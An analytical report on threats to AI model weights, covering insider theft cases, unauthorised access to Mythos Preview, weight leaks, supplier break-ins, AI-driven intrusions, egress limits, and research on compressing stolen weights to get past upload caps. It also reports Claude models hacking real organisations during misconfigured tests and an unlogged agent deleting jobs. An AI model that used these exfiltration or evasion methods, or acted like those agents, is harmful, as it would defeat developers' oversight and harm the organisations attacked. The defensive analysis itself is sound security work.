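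Judge Vince Chhabria threw out Ding's espionage convictions on 20 August, seven months after the verdict, but let the theft convictions stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The Justice Department had called the verdict the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges. Chhabria found too little evidence that Ding had known or intended, between May 2022 and April 2023, that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. Some of the clearest evidence about China's government was Ding's application to a state-backed talent programme in Shanghai, where he wrote of helping the country reach an international level of computing power. He applied in late 2023, after that period and months after the last upload.

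On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. The judge said the standard range of zero to six months did not fully reflect how serious the conduct was. The defence had asked for three months of home confinement, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. Ding must also pay Google nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller (2026), *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*.

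Sentences for taking a company's files vary widely. Chenguang Gong, an engineer in California, received 46 months after transferring more than 3,600 files from his employer and pleading guilty to one count, according to the US Department of Justice. The files concerned technology developed for the government to detect missile launches and help fighter planes evade missiles, which probably explains much of the difference between his sentence and others.

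Ding is appealing, and in October the State Department imposed sanctions on his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft tied to ex-Google* (Hess, 2026) reports that the sanctions cover five Chinese entities. Sanctions can reach companies abroad that a US court would struggle to punish, but they come long after the documents have been taken.

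The same laws would cover stolen weights if the developer had taken reasonable steps to protect them. The threat of prosecution would probably deter an employee with a career and a house in California, but one who expects to live abroad under a foreign government's protection has much less to fear. For an espionage charge, prosecutors would still have to prove what the employee knew at the time of the theft.

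### xAI's lawsuit and the listening device at OpenAI

Companies can also sue. xAI sued an engineer who left for OpenAI, alleging that he had taken confidential files. The Wall Street Journal compared the case to litigation between OpenAI and Apple over employees who allegedly took confidential files to their new jobs. These claims come from employers with a commercial interest in the outcome, and the Journal's report on xAI's claim mentions files but not model weights. A civil suit has one advantage over a prosecution. Once a company knows that someone has its files on a laptop, it can immediately ask a judge to order their return or deletion.

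On 30 September 2026, OpenAI's security team found a thumb-sized recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* (2026). The television was in a room that executives used for leadership meetings and briefings with government officials. The recorder was a circuit board with a microphone and a camera sensor, a model on sale for $24. It had been there for two days, according to RMF24's *Podsłuch w sercu OpenAI. Urządzenie ukryto za telewizorem*, a Polish summary of the BBC's reporting.

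Prosecutors accuse an engineer whom OpenAI hired in July 2025 of planting a recorder in one of the company's rooms. According to their complaint, he asked a workplace tool where the company's leaders and outside partners met. Someone also used a chatbot account linked to his wife to ask how to record audio and encrypt a memory card. No camera covered the room when the recorder was planted, but other cameras filmed him nearby. OpenAI then installed a camera in the room, and prosecutors say it filmed him checking behind the television on 5 October. That same day, security staff found a bag elsewhere in the building with his documents, his wallet and a similar recorder. OpenAI says it used its own AI to identify him. The company fired him and called the FBI, whose agents arrested him on 9 October.

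The engineer is charged only with illegally using a device to intercept conversations, which carries a maximum sentence of five years in prison. Prosecutors have not charged him with stealing trade secrets or acting for a foreign government, a point his lawyer, William Pernik, stressed. Pernik also called the allegations wholly out of character. The complaint mentions one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia for the engineer and two relatives. Pernik replied that the flight had been booked beforehand and that his client would not flee, and he asked people not to draw conclusions from the man's Saudi nationality. No court has yet tested the evidence.

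OpenAI found no files on the recorder's memory card and said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or removed weights, source code or customer data. The empty card leaves some doubt about what the device captured, because the chatbot questions also covered Wi-Fi and remote access. A recording of such meetings could reveal research plans or how the company protects its models. A recruiter could also use it to learn who controls access to the weights, but a thief would still have to get the weights some other way.

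Researchers interviewed for *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) concluded that AI companies need tighter controls on employees' access to sensitive information. In this case, the weak control may have been the door to a room that only executives and their assistants could book. Prosecutors say the engineer had no authority to enter the room, but he apparently did so at least once.

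### The unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and restricted it to about 50 organisations because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Two weeks later, Bloomberg reported that a group without authorisation had been using it since the first day. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) and The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) summarise Bloomberg's story. For comparison, The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes Anthropic's own August risk report in detail.

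| Detail | Bloomberg, April | Anthropic, August |
|---|---|---|
| Who | A private Discord group, with one member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models | A few contractors at data-labelling firms |
| How they got in | The contractor's credentials, details from a data breach at the start-up Mercor, and a guess at the model's web address | A flaw in a data-collection platform, through which they obtained a key for the models |
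| How long | From 7 April until at least the report of 21 April | Several weeks, with Mythos Preview available for about two |
| Other models | Other unreleased models, according to Bloomberg's source | Models outside their assigned work |
| How it came out | Screenshots and a live demonstration for Bloomberg | An outside tip in April |

The two accounts very probably describe one incident. The month, the model and the two weeks match, and in both accounts the access was in a supplier's environment and extended to other models. The outside tip may have come from Bloomberg's reporters when they asked Anthropic for comment, though nobody has confirmed this. The accounts differ mainly on the method and on who took part. Both could be right if a contractor obtained a key through the flaw and shared it with the forum, but this is a guess. Neither account states that the two incidents are the same,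 so there is a small chance that two groups got in during the same two weeks.

*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) repeated Bloomberg's statement that the group still had access, whereas Anthropic says it contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. Both can be true if Anthropic learned of the problem only shortly before the story appeared, after two weeks in which none of its own alarms had stopped the group.

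According to Anthropic, the group gained access to the model but not to its weights or any customer data. The group told Bloomberg that it had avoided cybersecurity tasks, reportedly so that Anthropic wouldn't notice. The version it used ran without the biology classifiers.

David Lindner, security chief at the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the leak was bound to happen. He estimated that thousands of people across the partner companies probably had access. He also inferred that China must already have had the model, but the only evidence he offered was how easy this leak had been.

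### Recipients who leaked LLaMA and a Mistral model

Two older leaks happened after a developer gave the weights themselves to outsiders. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters, and sent the weights to researchers who applied and agreed to its terms. About a week later somebody posted a download link on the forum 4chan, and the public obtained the complete weights.

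In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called "miqu" to Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French company Mistral, then confirmed that it was a compressed copy of one of Mistral's older models, leaked by an employee of an early customer. Mistral had watermarked the copy with a hidden mark that can help trace a file's source. A watermark may discourage leaks by recipients who fear being identified, but it doesn't stop anyone from using the file.

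Neither leaker needed to break into anything. Both leaked models are far behind current ones, so the leaks do little practical damage today, but the same access arrangement would be much riskier with a dangerous checkpoint. A developer can instead give partners and outside testers access through an interface and keep the model files on its own systems.

### Screening, monitoring and exit checks

Background checks can reveal a false identity, an undisclosed employer or a serious criminal record. They are much less useful against someone who changes after joining. Ding had worked at Google for about three years before the first upload, and his involvement with both companies that prosecutors linked him to began later. Repeated checks and a duty to disclose outside work would help somewhat. But a person hiding a second job will probably not disclose it, so the developer needs to compare the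 answers with public records, such as company registers and conference programmes.

Developers often leave the screening of contractors to the firms that employ them. Anthropic reported in August that from May 2025 to April 2026 roughly 50,000 people, vetted only by outside vendors, used its models to provide human feedback while the biology classifiers were off. Many of the vendors could not have screened out even the less capable kind of weapons-maker that Anthropic worries about, and the company wrote that such a person could probably have got a job at one of them before April 2026. A later review of the transcripts found no clearly concerning misuse. These workers could talk to a model but had no access to its weights. The same gap in screening would be far more serious at a firm that runs a developer's servers.

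Security training costs little and covers the stage when outsiders try to recruit staff, which software can't detect. OpenAI tells staff not to wear its logo outside the office, to use privacy screens on their devices on public transport, and to wipe whiteboards in case someone has recruited a cleaner. Nobody has published evidence of how many recruitment attempts such training has exposed.

Monitoring has a mixed record, and even a successful alarm may only limit the loss. Google missed Ding's last upload. Three months later, in August 2023, it revoked another engineer's access after its internal systems detected her activity, according to L'Orient Today's *US charges engineers with sending Google trade secrets to Iran*. US prosecutors have charged her with stealing trade secrets about phone processors. The charges are unproven, and prosecutors say that she and others had already copied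 hundreds of files.

The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes Anthropic's commitment to reach an "eyes on everything" state, in which the company would log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for security threats and concerning behaviour by insiders, whether people or AI systems. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes an employee who gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Nobody was logging that employee's use of AI, and Anthropic learned of the problem when an agent deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic says its current security standard does not cover sophisticated insiders, and that no leading developer can yet stop them.

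A central log of everything researchers do is also a security risk, because it would contain many of the methods a rival wants to steal. Anyone who can read it needs at least as much supervision as the researchers.

Exit checks matter because employees in this industry change jobs often. At a minimum, the developer should close every account on the day someone leaves, collect company devices and replace any shared password the person knew. It also needs to review what the person copied, and Ding's case suggests looking back at least a year or two. The developer may not know when a contractor has left, because the supplier may move the worker to another project without saying so. The worker's access then stays open unless it expires automatically.

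### Suspicion by nationality, whistleblowers and false alarms

Several Trump administration officials consider it a security weakness that AI companies employ Chinese nationals, and some allege that these employees share secrets with Beijing. Nationality is a very weak test of who is dangerous, though it matters somewhat because a government can threaten its citizens' relatives at home in ways that it can't threaten a foreigner's.

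Suppose a developer has 5,000 employees, five of whom will misuse their access this year, and 1,000 of the 5,000 come from one country. Suppose also that people from that country are ten times as likely as their colleagues to be among the five, which is a generous assumption with no data behind it. If each of the other 4,000 has a chance r of being an insider, then

4,000 × r + 1,000 × 10r = 5,

so r is about 0.036 per cent. The 1,000 would include between three and four insiders and about 996 innocent people, and one or two of the five would come from the rest of the staff. A rule that excluded everyone from that country would cost the developer 1,000 employees and still leave it with insiders. China supplies much of the world's best AI talent, so the cost to research would be high. Treating people as suspects could also give some of them the grievance that the developer fears. US law generally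 forbids employers to discriminate by national origin in any case. A developer can ask everyone who can reach the weights about foreign pressure and offer help to those who face it, which deals with the real danger without singling anyone out.

Whistleblowers are harder to deal with because their activity can look much like espionage in a log. An employee who gathers evidence that a company has hidden a danger may open files outside their own project, copy them and contact outsiders. Cybernews' *OpenAI hounds AI safety advocate over alleged link to Elon Musk* (2025) quotes Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who says California's SB 53 created protections for whistleblowers at large AI companies. Calvin also alleges that OpenAI subpoenaed his private messages, including those with former employees, as part of its lawsuit with Musk, and that it meant to intimidate critics. Whatever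 OpenAI's reasons were, staff who read such a story might well hesitate to contact a regulator from a monitored laptop.

A developer could reduce the harm that monitoring does to whistleblowers by keeping security logs away from managers and barring investigators from using them to trace protected reports. Whistleblowers seldom need weights, because a memo or a test result shows what a company knew. A copied checkpoint would prove little and could do great damage. Very strict monitoring of the machines that hold weights therefore harms whistleblowers much less than equally strict monitoring of documents and messages.

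The arithmetic of false alarms favours the same choice. Take the 5,000 employees again, and a system that flags four of the five insiders but also wrongly flags 2 per cent of honest staff in the year. It produces

0.02 × 4,995 ≈ 100 false alarms and 4 true ones,

so about 96 per cent of the people it flags have done nothing wrong. Investigators would have to question around 25 innocent people for every insider they found. The rates are invented, but when insiders are this rare, any alarm triggered by ordinary behaviour will give a similar result.

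Filtering the alarms more strictly can discard true ones. Anthropic uses automated monitors to look for misbehaviour by its AI agents, and a second stage reduces false alarms by a factor of about 185. By thezvi's reading, that stage also discards most of the true alarms in two cases.

An alarm avoids much of this trade-off if it is triggered by something honest staff almost never do. If it went off only when someone copied a whole checkpoint out of the protected store, and wrongly flagged one employee in 10,000 a year, the same company would see about one false alarm every two years. It would have missed Ding, however, because he took documents rather than a checkpoint.

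## Break-ins by criminal groups and states

An employee starts with an account, a badge and some idea of where the checkpoints are, but an outsider has to find substitutes for all three, usually in several steps. The attacker first gains a foothold, such as a single laptop, server or mailbox, then looks for more passwords and weaker machines and moves towards the systems that store or run the weights. Finally, the attacker has to read the files and copy them out. In most publicly known intrusions at AI companies, the attackers did not get close to the weights.

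### Stolen credentials

A working credential is often the easiest way in, because the system treats whoever holds it as a legitimate user. The attacker has to find one, buy one or trick somebody into giving it up. Programmers leave many credentials where strangers can look. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a French-speaking criminal who downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched their code for passwords and keys. The criminal also collected stolen access tokens for GitHub, a site where programmers store code. These two collections gave the criminal a way into most of the confirmed victims.

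Requiring a second proof of identity at login helps, but less than many people assume. A Russian espionage group described in the same report got into email accounts mainly by tricking people into completing a genuine login process that gave the attacker access. Other thieves steal session tokens, which prove that a user has already logged in, so the thieves never have to log in themselves.

A stolen credential gives an attacker the access its owner had. In March 2026 attackers stole a key from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, after a bug switched off the login check on a researcher's server. They used up about $600,000 of free credits for public models in three weeks, according to SC Media's *METR discloses 2 security incidents, including $600,000 model credit theft* (2026). METR didn't notice at first because its own use was heavy and the key had no spending limit. The key gave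 no access to weights, so the main loss was the credits. Credential isolation is meant to limit losses in this way by letting each credential open only what one task needs.

METR faced a longer campaign in May from attackers who wanted access to frontier models (the most capable ones). They used automated tools to search its public systems for flaws and tried passwords leaked from other sites. METR found no evidence that they reached non-public data. Testers such as METR are an obvious target because developers often give them access to models before anyone else.

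### Known and unknown software flaws

Some software flaws already have a published fix, and an attacker only needs to find a victim who hasn't installed it. A zero-day, a flaw with no fix yet, is harder to exploit because the attacker has to discover it or buy it from someone who has. Both kinds of flaw give the attacker control of the machine that runs the software, and often of whatever that machine can reach. Developers can protect against known flaws by installing updates quickly, but they can only limit the damage from a zero-day, for example by making sure that a public web server has no route to the machines that hold the weights.

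Many break-ins don't require a sophisticated vulnerability. During misconfigured security tests in 2026, Claude models got into the systems of three real organisations. According to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude AI hacked three companies during cyber tests* (2026), they used basic techniques such as guessing weak passwords and finding services that required no login. A developer that spends heavily on defending against rare, expensive attacks can still lose data through an unsecured test server.

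### Compromised suppliers and software packages

A developer runs a lot of software that other people wrote, and gives data to firms whose security may be worse than its own. An attacker who controls one of these suppliers can use it to reach its customers. This takes patience, because the attacker has to pick the right supplier and sometimes wait for the victim to install an altered update.

The unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 began partly with two linked break-ins. A group called TeamPCP compromised LiteLLM, a free tool that programmers use to connect to AI models. A second group, Lapsus$, used that to break into Mercor, a company that recruits people to give feedback on AI, and allegedly took about 4 TB of data. According to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*, the data showed the pattern Anthropic uses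 for its models' addresses, which helped a third group guess the address of Mythos. Anthropic said it had detected no compromise of its own systems, only a possible one at a supplier, according to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*.

A break-in at one supplier can expose many of its customers. Anthropic describes criminals who broke into a company that rents out software and extracted data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. For weight theft, the worst case is an altered package in the software that trains or runs the model, because that software has to read the weights.

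Developers can detect tampering in transit by comparing a package's hash with the one its maker published. This doesn't catch alterations an attacker made before the maker released the package, so developers also need to review changes before installing them and stop programs that handle weights from contacting the internet.

### Tampered hardware and physical access

Someone who alters a server or network card before delivery may be able to read the data passing through it at a level that ordinary security software doesn't monitor. The attacker needs engineers who know the device well, a way to get the altered part to the right customer, and access to a factory, delivery route or repair workshop. Few criminals have all of these, but a large state might.

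Buying from trusted makers and inspecting deliveries reduce this risk. Attestation, in which hardware produces a signed record of the code it runs, can reveal altered software, but it is much less useful if the attacker has tampered with the part that does the signing. Limits on outgoing traffic can make it harder to send stolen data out, even when nobody has found the altered part.

Thieves who want physical access to the weights need someone inside the data centre, such as a technician, a guard or an intruder dressed as one. That person might remove a disk, attach a device to a machine or tap a cable. Encryption protects the data on a stolen disk as long as the key is stored elsewhere. A running machine is more exposed, because ordinary chips hold the weights unencrypted in memory while they work. Guards, locked cabinets and escorts for visitors make access harder, but a developer that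 rents space relies partly on another company's guards and technicians.

No publicly known theft of weights has used tampered hardware or a break-in at a data centre. Both methods would be expensive and hard for the victim to discover, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence about whether states use them.

### The theft of NovelAI's image model

The clearest public case of outsiders obtaining a company's model files involves NovelAI, a paid service for writing stories and making pictures, run by the American company Anlatan. NovelAI launched its image generator on 3 October 2022, and within days the service's private code was circulating online.

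Anlatan (2022) sent GitHub a legal demand at the end of November to remove a repository that linked to the leaked files. Anlatan wrote that it had twice caught the same user distributing "our model and development code", and listed 23 copies of the repository under other people's accounts. In *anything-v3.0 DMCA著作権法侵害の疑い*, the Hugging Face user mamoretyosakukenho reposted what appears to be a similar demand to Google about leaked NovelAI checkpoints. This is weaker evidence, because another commenter called the user's comments spam, but it is consistent with Anlatan's demand to GitHub.

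Anlatan didn't explain in its demand to GitHub how the thief got in. Some of the code came from a private repository, which suggests that someone reached the company's code storage. The model was a customised version of Stable Diffusion, whose weights were already public, so the thief gained only Anlatan's improvements. The 23 copies nearly two months later illustrate how little a developer can do once the files have leaked.

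### The intrusions at OpenAI and Anthropic

In early 2023 a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI's employees discussed their latest technology, and stole details from the conversations. The New York Times first reported this in July 2024, citing two people familiar with the incident. The hacker didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models, according to a Reuters summary of the story carried by Carrier Management (2024). Executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government (Verdict, 2024), but nobody has published the evidence for that belief.

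OpenAI told its staff and board about the breach in April 2023 but didn't tell the public. It didn't inform law enforcement either, according to Fox Business' *Hacker accessed OpenAI's internal AI details in 2023 breach* (2024). The press learned of it roughly 15 months later. Stealing conversations is closer to stealing research knowledge than to stealing weights, though staff may also mention in such a forum where the company keeps its models and who looks after them.

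Anthropic had a comparable breach in October 2026, but this time the intruders reported it themselves. Cathedral, a start-up founded by former members of DOGE, the US government's cost-cutting body, was taking part in Anthropic's bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding flaws. Anthropic had invited reports from researchers in general and had not hired Cathedral, though some accounts suggest it had. Cathedral got in through flaws in other companies' business software. It reached meeting transcripts, details of salaries and job offers, and messages on Slack, Anthropic's staff chat service, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*. The Slack messages included discussions of Anthropic's leading models, according to Inc. Russia's summary of the original Washington Post report. Anthropic says that Cathedral did not reach source code or weights.

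Cathedral called this a wake-up call for every American company. Anthropic replied that Cathedral had exaggerated the consequences for national security and had broken the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it did. Each has a commercial reason for its view. Cathedral sells cybersecurity to the US government, and the story appeared hours after Anthropic had filed to go public. Alex Stamos, security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings and called them serious. He thought they exposed a gap in how Anthropic deals with outside software suppliers.

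Anthropic's monitoring detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day. It then disconnected the affected services until their makers confirmed they had fixed the flaws. An anonymous official in the Trump administration reasoned that if a new company could do this, China probably could too. That is plausible for the business systems that Cathedral reached. The inference is much weaker for the weights, because Cathedral never demonstrated a way from those systems to the machines that hold them.

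### Whether anyone has stolen frontier weights

According to Bengio and colleagues, nobody had confirmed and publicly documented a theft of model weights as of December 2025. Taken literally, that is hard to reconcile with the case of NovelAI, whose owner, Anlatan, complained about strangers distributing its model. The most likely explanation is that their report covers general-purpose AI and frontier risks, and a small company's image generator is neither general-purpose nor at the frontier. Anlatan's demand also documents what people did with the files after the break-in, rather than the break-in itself.

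For frontier models, the statement still appears to hold in October 2026. The earlier leaks of LLaMA and a Mistral model came from people who had received the weights with permission. Anthropic says that Cathedral didn't reach any weights, and in the Mythos case it reported no sign that its own systems were compromised. No independent investigator has published a check of either statement, and a company whose weights had been stolen would have strong reasons not to disclose it.

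The victim of a break-in may not notice it. When Anthropic found that Claude had broken into three organisations during its tests, two had noticed nothing until Anthropic contacted them, and it was still trying to reach the third. The earliest break-ins happened in April, and Anthropic sent its warnings on 27 July. The three organisations were probably easier to break into than an AI company, but Claude also made no special effort to hide.

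How much the silence should reassure anyone depends on who the thief would be. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a certain state has stolen a frontier checkpoint, and that such a theft would become public within a year only 10 per cent of the time. After a year without news, the chance that the theft happened is

(0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90) ≈ 0.09.

The year of silence has lowered the estimate only from 10 to 9 per cent. For an extortion gang that would reveal itself 80 per cent of the time, the same calculation gives about 2 per cent. The starting figures are invented, but the difference they illustrate is real. Silence is decent evidence that no gang is trying to sell a frontier model, but it is almost no evidence about whether a patient intelligence service has stolen one.

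### How gangs and states work differently

Criminal groups usually want something they can turn into money quickly. Anthropic's report describes several suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and threatening to publish it unless the victim pays. Such groups usually go straight to the databases and look for customer records. At one technology provider they took more than a terabyte of data, including millions of payment card records, and put it on a public website to increase the pressure to pay. They also resell access and use one victim's accounts to attack others. Some stole companies' keys for AI services and, without the victim's knowledge, used one key for about three weeks to run AI for attacks on other organisations.

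A criminal gang might come across a checkpoint by accident while looking for customer data. It would probably recognise the checkpoint's value, since the developer would pay a great deal to keep it private. But paying wouldn't solve much, because the developer couldn't confirm that the gang had deleted every copy.

States can take longer over a break-in and choose their targets. The Russian group in Anthropic's report, which Anthropic links to the espionage group Midnight Blizzard, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. It broke into at least three companies that run hotel guest WiFi so it could infect the phones and laptops of particular guests, such as Ukrainian officials and drone makers. A state could use the same method against an AI researcher at a conference. The group also stole the complete development kit for a drone's vision system and spent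 several days working out how the product was built, including its unannounced parts. A state that does this for a drone component would presumably put at least as much effort into stealing a frontier model.

Besides recruiting insiders, a state can break into a supplier and wait a year before using the access. Criminal groups also attack suppliers, as the Mercor case shows, but they need income, so they tend to make money from their access early.

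Criminal groups and states are now harder to tell apart by their methods. According to Anthropic, a single criminal or state spy can now run a campaign against many victims that would have needed a skilled team a year earlier. Investigators used to treat a sophisticated attack as a sign that a state was responsible, but Anthropic no longer considers that sign reliable.

### How AI systems lower the cost of an intrusion

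In November 2025 Anthropic announced what it believed was the first large cyberattack that ran mostly without people. Hackers it thought were probably working for the Chinese state used Claude against roughly 30 organisations, and only a small number of the attacks succeeded, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its Claude AI chatbot in cyberattacks*. The hackers pretended to work for a security company and split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless. By September 2026 Anthropic had seen the same way of working, with people mostly choosing the targets and reviewing the AI's results, in every class of attacker it investigated.

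AI saves attackers labour at nearly every stage. It can quickly analyse a victim's unfamiliar systems, write tools for use on those systems and sort the stolen data. One ShinyHunters affiliate, using AI agents for almost all of the work, collected over 2,100 sets of login tokens from more than 40 companies in about 34 hours. In another case, attackers went from one stolen token to full control of a company's cloud systems in roughly three hours, so a security team that reviews its logs once a day would have found the attack only after it was over.

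The Russian group used AI to evade antivirus products, which recognise hostile software partly by previously identified features. Attackers used to have to rebuild their tools by hand after each discovery. The group's AI agents checked whether security products detected its software and, if so, rewrote it until they didn't. Anthropic says that, at least in theory, capable attackers can now get past such detection faster than defenders can update it. Monitoring for large amounts of data leaving the weight store is much less vulnerable to this tactic because it doesn't depend on recognising the attacker's tools.

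Attempts are also cheap. At the UK AI Security Institute's prices for one very long simulated attack, the $10,000 budget that RAND assumes for a lone professional attacker would pay for about 117 attempts with Claude Opus 4.6 or 8,400 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. However, a cheaper model may need many more attempts or never succeed. Researchers also design simulated networks to be solvable, whereas a real developer may notice the first attempt and fix the weakness.

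Cathedral's human researchers spent several days trying to break into Anthropic through its own software and failed. Cathedral then turned to tools from other companies, and its AI agents succeeded in under 12 hours. The agents had an easier target, which partly explains their success. Several security researchers saw a basic weakness in outside software rather than a sophisticated AI attack, according to Independent en Español's *Startup de inteligencia artificial logra hackear a Anthropic*.

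Anthropic's evidence is also limited because the company sees only attackers who use its own models, chose these cases for being notable rather than typical, and has no matching group of attackers who worked without AI. Even so, the times and quantities are hard to explain by ordinary human effort. The attackers in its cyber cases used only Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos. Someone who stole the weights of Mythos 5 would have a stronger hacking tool than any of these attackers had, and could use it to attack another developer without anyone being able to cut off their access.

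Defenders benefit from the same abilities. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used Mythos to find and fix more than 270 flaws, according to Tom's Hardware. An AI developer can search its own code in the same way, but it can't repair a supplier's software by itself, and it has to find every serious flaw, while an attacker needs only one or two. AI gives an attacker much less help in getting into a locked data centre, or in getting around a rule that a second person must approve any copy of the weights.

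## Moving stolen weights out: file size, compression and network limits

An intruder who can read the weights still has to copy them to a machine outside the developer's control. This is usually easy with documents, but a large model's checkpoint is so big that copying it takes either a fast connection or a long time, and the developer controls the connection's speed.

### How long a transfer takes

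Network speeds are in bits per second, and a byte is eight bits, so 2 TB of weights is 16 trillion bits. Over a connection of 1 gigabit (a billion bits) a second, the copy takes

16,000,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000,000 = 16,000 seconds,

or about 4.4 hours. A thief could start after the staff go home and finish before they return. At 1 megabit (a million bits) a second, the same copy takes 16 million seconds, or about 185 days.

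| File, for a model of one trillion parameters | Size | At 1 gigabit a second | At 1 megabit a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights with training state | 14 TB | 31 hours | 3.5 years |
| Weights alone | 2 TB | 4.4 hours | 185 days |
| Copy at half a byte per weight | 0.5 TB | 1.1 hours | 46 days |
| Weights compressed sixteenfold | 125 GB | 17 minutes | 11.6 days |
| LoRA adapter | 6 GB | 48 seconds | 13 hours |

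An egress limit keeps the outgoing connection near the slow end of this range. If a transfer takes 185 days, the developer has that long to notice it. The model might also lose much of its value before the transfer finishes, since open models may catch up.

The limit has to apply to the whole site. If each of 10,000 servers could send 1 megabit a second, an intruder who controlled all of them could send a different piece of the model from each and finish in 27 minutes.

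### Setting an egress limit

Ryan Greenblatt worked out the idea of upload limits in detail in 2024, in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*. Its main attraction is that counting the data on one cable is simple, and the limit holds even if an attacker controls every server behind it. Greenblatt, who stressed that he was not a security expert, thought there was about a 25 per cent chance that upload limits could cheaply force thieves to get past the building's physical security. He gave a 60 per cent chance to the weaker claim that limits, along with some effort to compress the model's answers, would be a useful line of defence.

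The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which sets out controls for RAND's highest security level, calls for hardware to enforce the cap on outbound bandwidth. An intruder might change a software setting remotely but can't speed up a physically slow link. According to the standard, this approach requires the model to be much larger than the answers that have to leave. Otherwise, the developer needs other controls.

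Popular models may not meet that condition. Roy Rinberg, in *text compression can help secure model weights* (2026), guessed that OpenAI produces about 1 TB of text a day and that a frontier model is also about 1 TB. A cap that let all of this text through would delay a thief by only a day. A commenter on the post put both at 1 to 10 TB, counting the text per data centre, so the ratio is much the same. In 2024 Greenblatt thought a top model's lifetime output might be about the size of its weights, though he allowed that it could be a few orders of magnitude larger. On Rinberg's figures, a year's text is 365 times the size of the model.

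But an intruder couldn't use the whole allowance. Another commenter pointed out that if stolen data filled the connection for 24 hours, every customer's request would fail and somebody would notice. The thief is mostly limited to the spare capacity the developer keeps for busy periods. If the cap is 1 TB a day and customers use 0.8 TB, a thief using the remaining 0.2 TB could take a 2 TB model in ten days. Monitoring can shorten the time available. Anthropic announced preliminary limits in 2025 and pairs them with systems that block suspicious traffic.

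Developers can set a tighter cap on outgoing data by compressing legitimate traffic. One method places copies of the same small, unimportant language model on both sides of the limit. The inner copy predicts each word of the strong model's answer, and the server sends only the bits needed to correct the predictions. The outer copy uses these bits to rebuild the text. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) reduced chatbot text to about a tenth of its size this way without losing a word. When they also asked the model to rewrite its answers concisely, the text shrank to about 3 per cent of its original size. If all traffic compressed equally well, the one-day delay in Rinberg's example would become ten days without the rewriting, or about a month with it.

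Rinberg and colleagues' most extreme method sends just ten bits per problem. A small model attempts the problem, a strong model answers ten yes-or-no questions about the attempt, and the small model tries again. Of the problems that only the strong model had first solved, this fixed 23 to 72 per cent on easier tests and 7 to 38 per cent on harder ones. Much of the improvement came from the second try itself. On one set of school maths problems, the small model fixed 23 per cent with the strong model's help and 19 per cent when it answered its own questions. Rinberg doesn't consider the method ready for real products.

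### How far a thief can compress the weights

A thief can compress data too. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who has taken over a server that answers users and can read the unencrypted weights. The attacker has nobody inside the building, so the weights must leave over the network. The developer limits the traffic and inspects its format, so the attacker has to hide the weights inside ordinary-looking answers to fake accounts.

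Companies usually compress a model to run it more cheaply, so the compressed copy has to work well and quickly without further training. A thief needs the file to be small only during the transfer, and can then expand it to full size and train it for days to repair the damage from compression. To repair the smaller of two test models, Brown and colleagues trained it on a billion tokens, roughly 0.01 per cent of the number its makers had used. A model with random weights did no better than guessing after the same training, so the repaired model's abilities came from the compressed copy.

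The scores below are for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam where guessing earns about 25 per cent. The original models use 16 bits per weight.

| Model | Bits per weight | Reduction in size | Score after repair | Original score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 2.03 | 8 times | 55.5 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 1.15 | 14 times | 54.9 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.58 | 28 times | 48.4 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.01 | 5 times | 65.5 | 70.5 |
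| Qwen2-7B | 2.26 | 7 times | 61.2 | 70.5 |
| Qwen2-7B | 1.5 | 11 times | 48.5 | 70.5 |

The paper describes the 1.15-bit result as sixteenfold compression, although 16 divided by 1.15 is about 14. Brown and Mazeika had already claimed up to sixteenfold compression in 2024, in *How Does LLM Compression Affect Weight Exfiltration Attacks?* The larger model did much worse, losing 22 points at elevenfold compression. It had only a twentieth as much repair training, which may explain the loss, but nobody has shown that more training would fix it.

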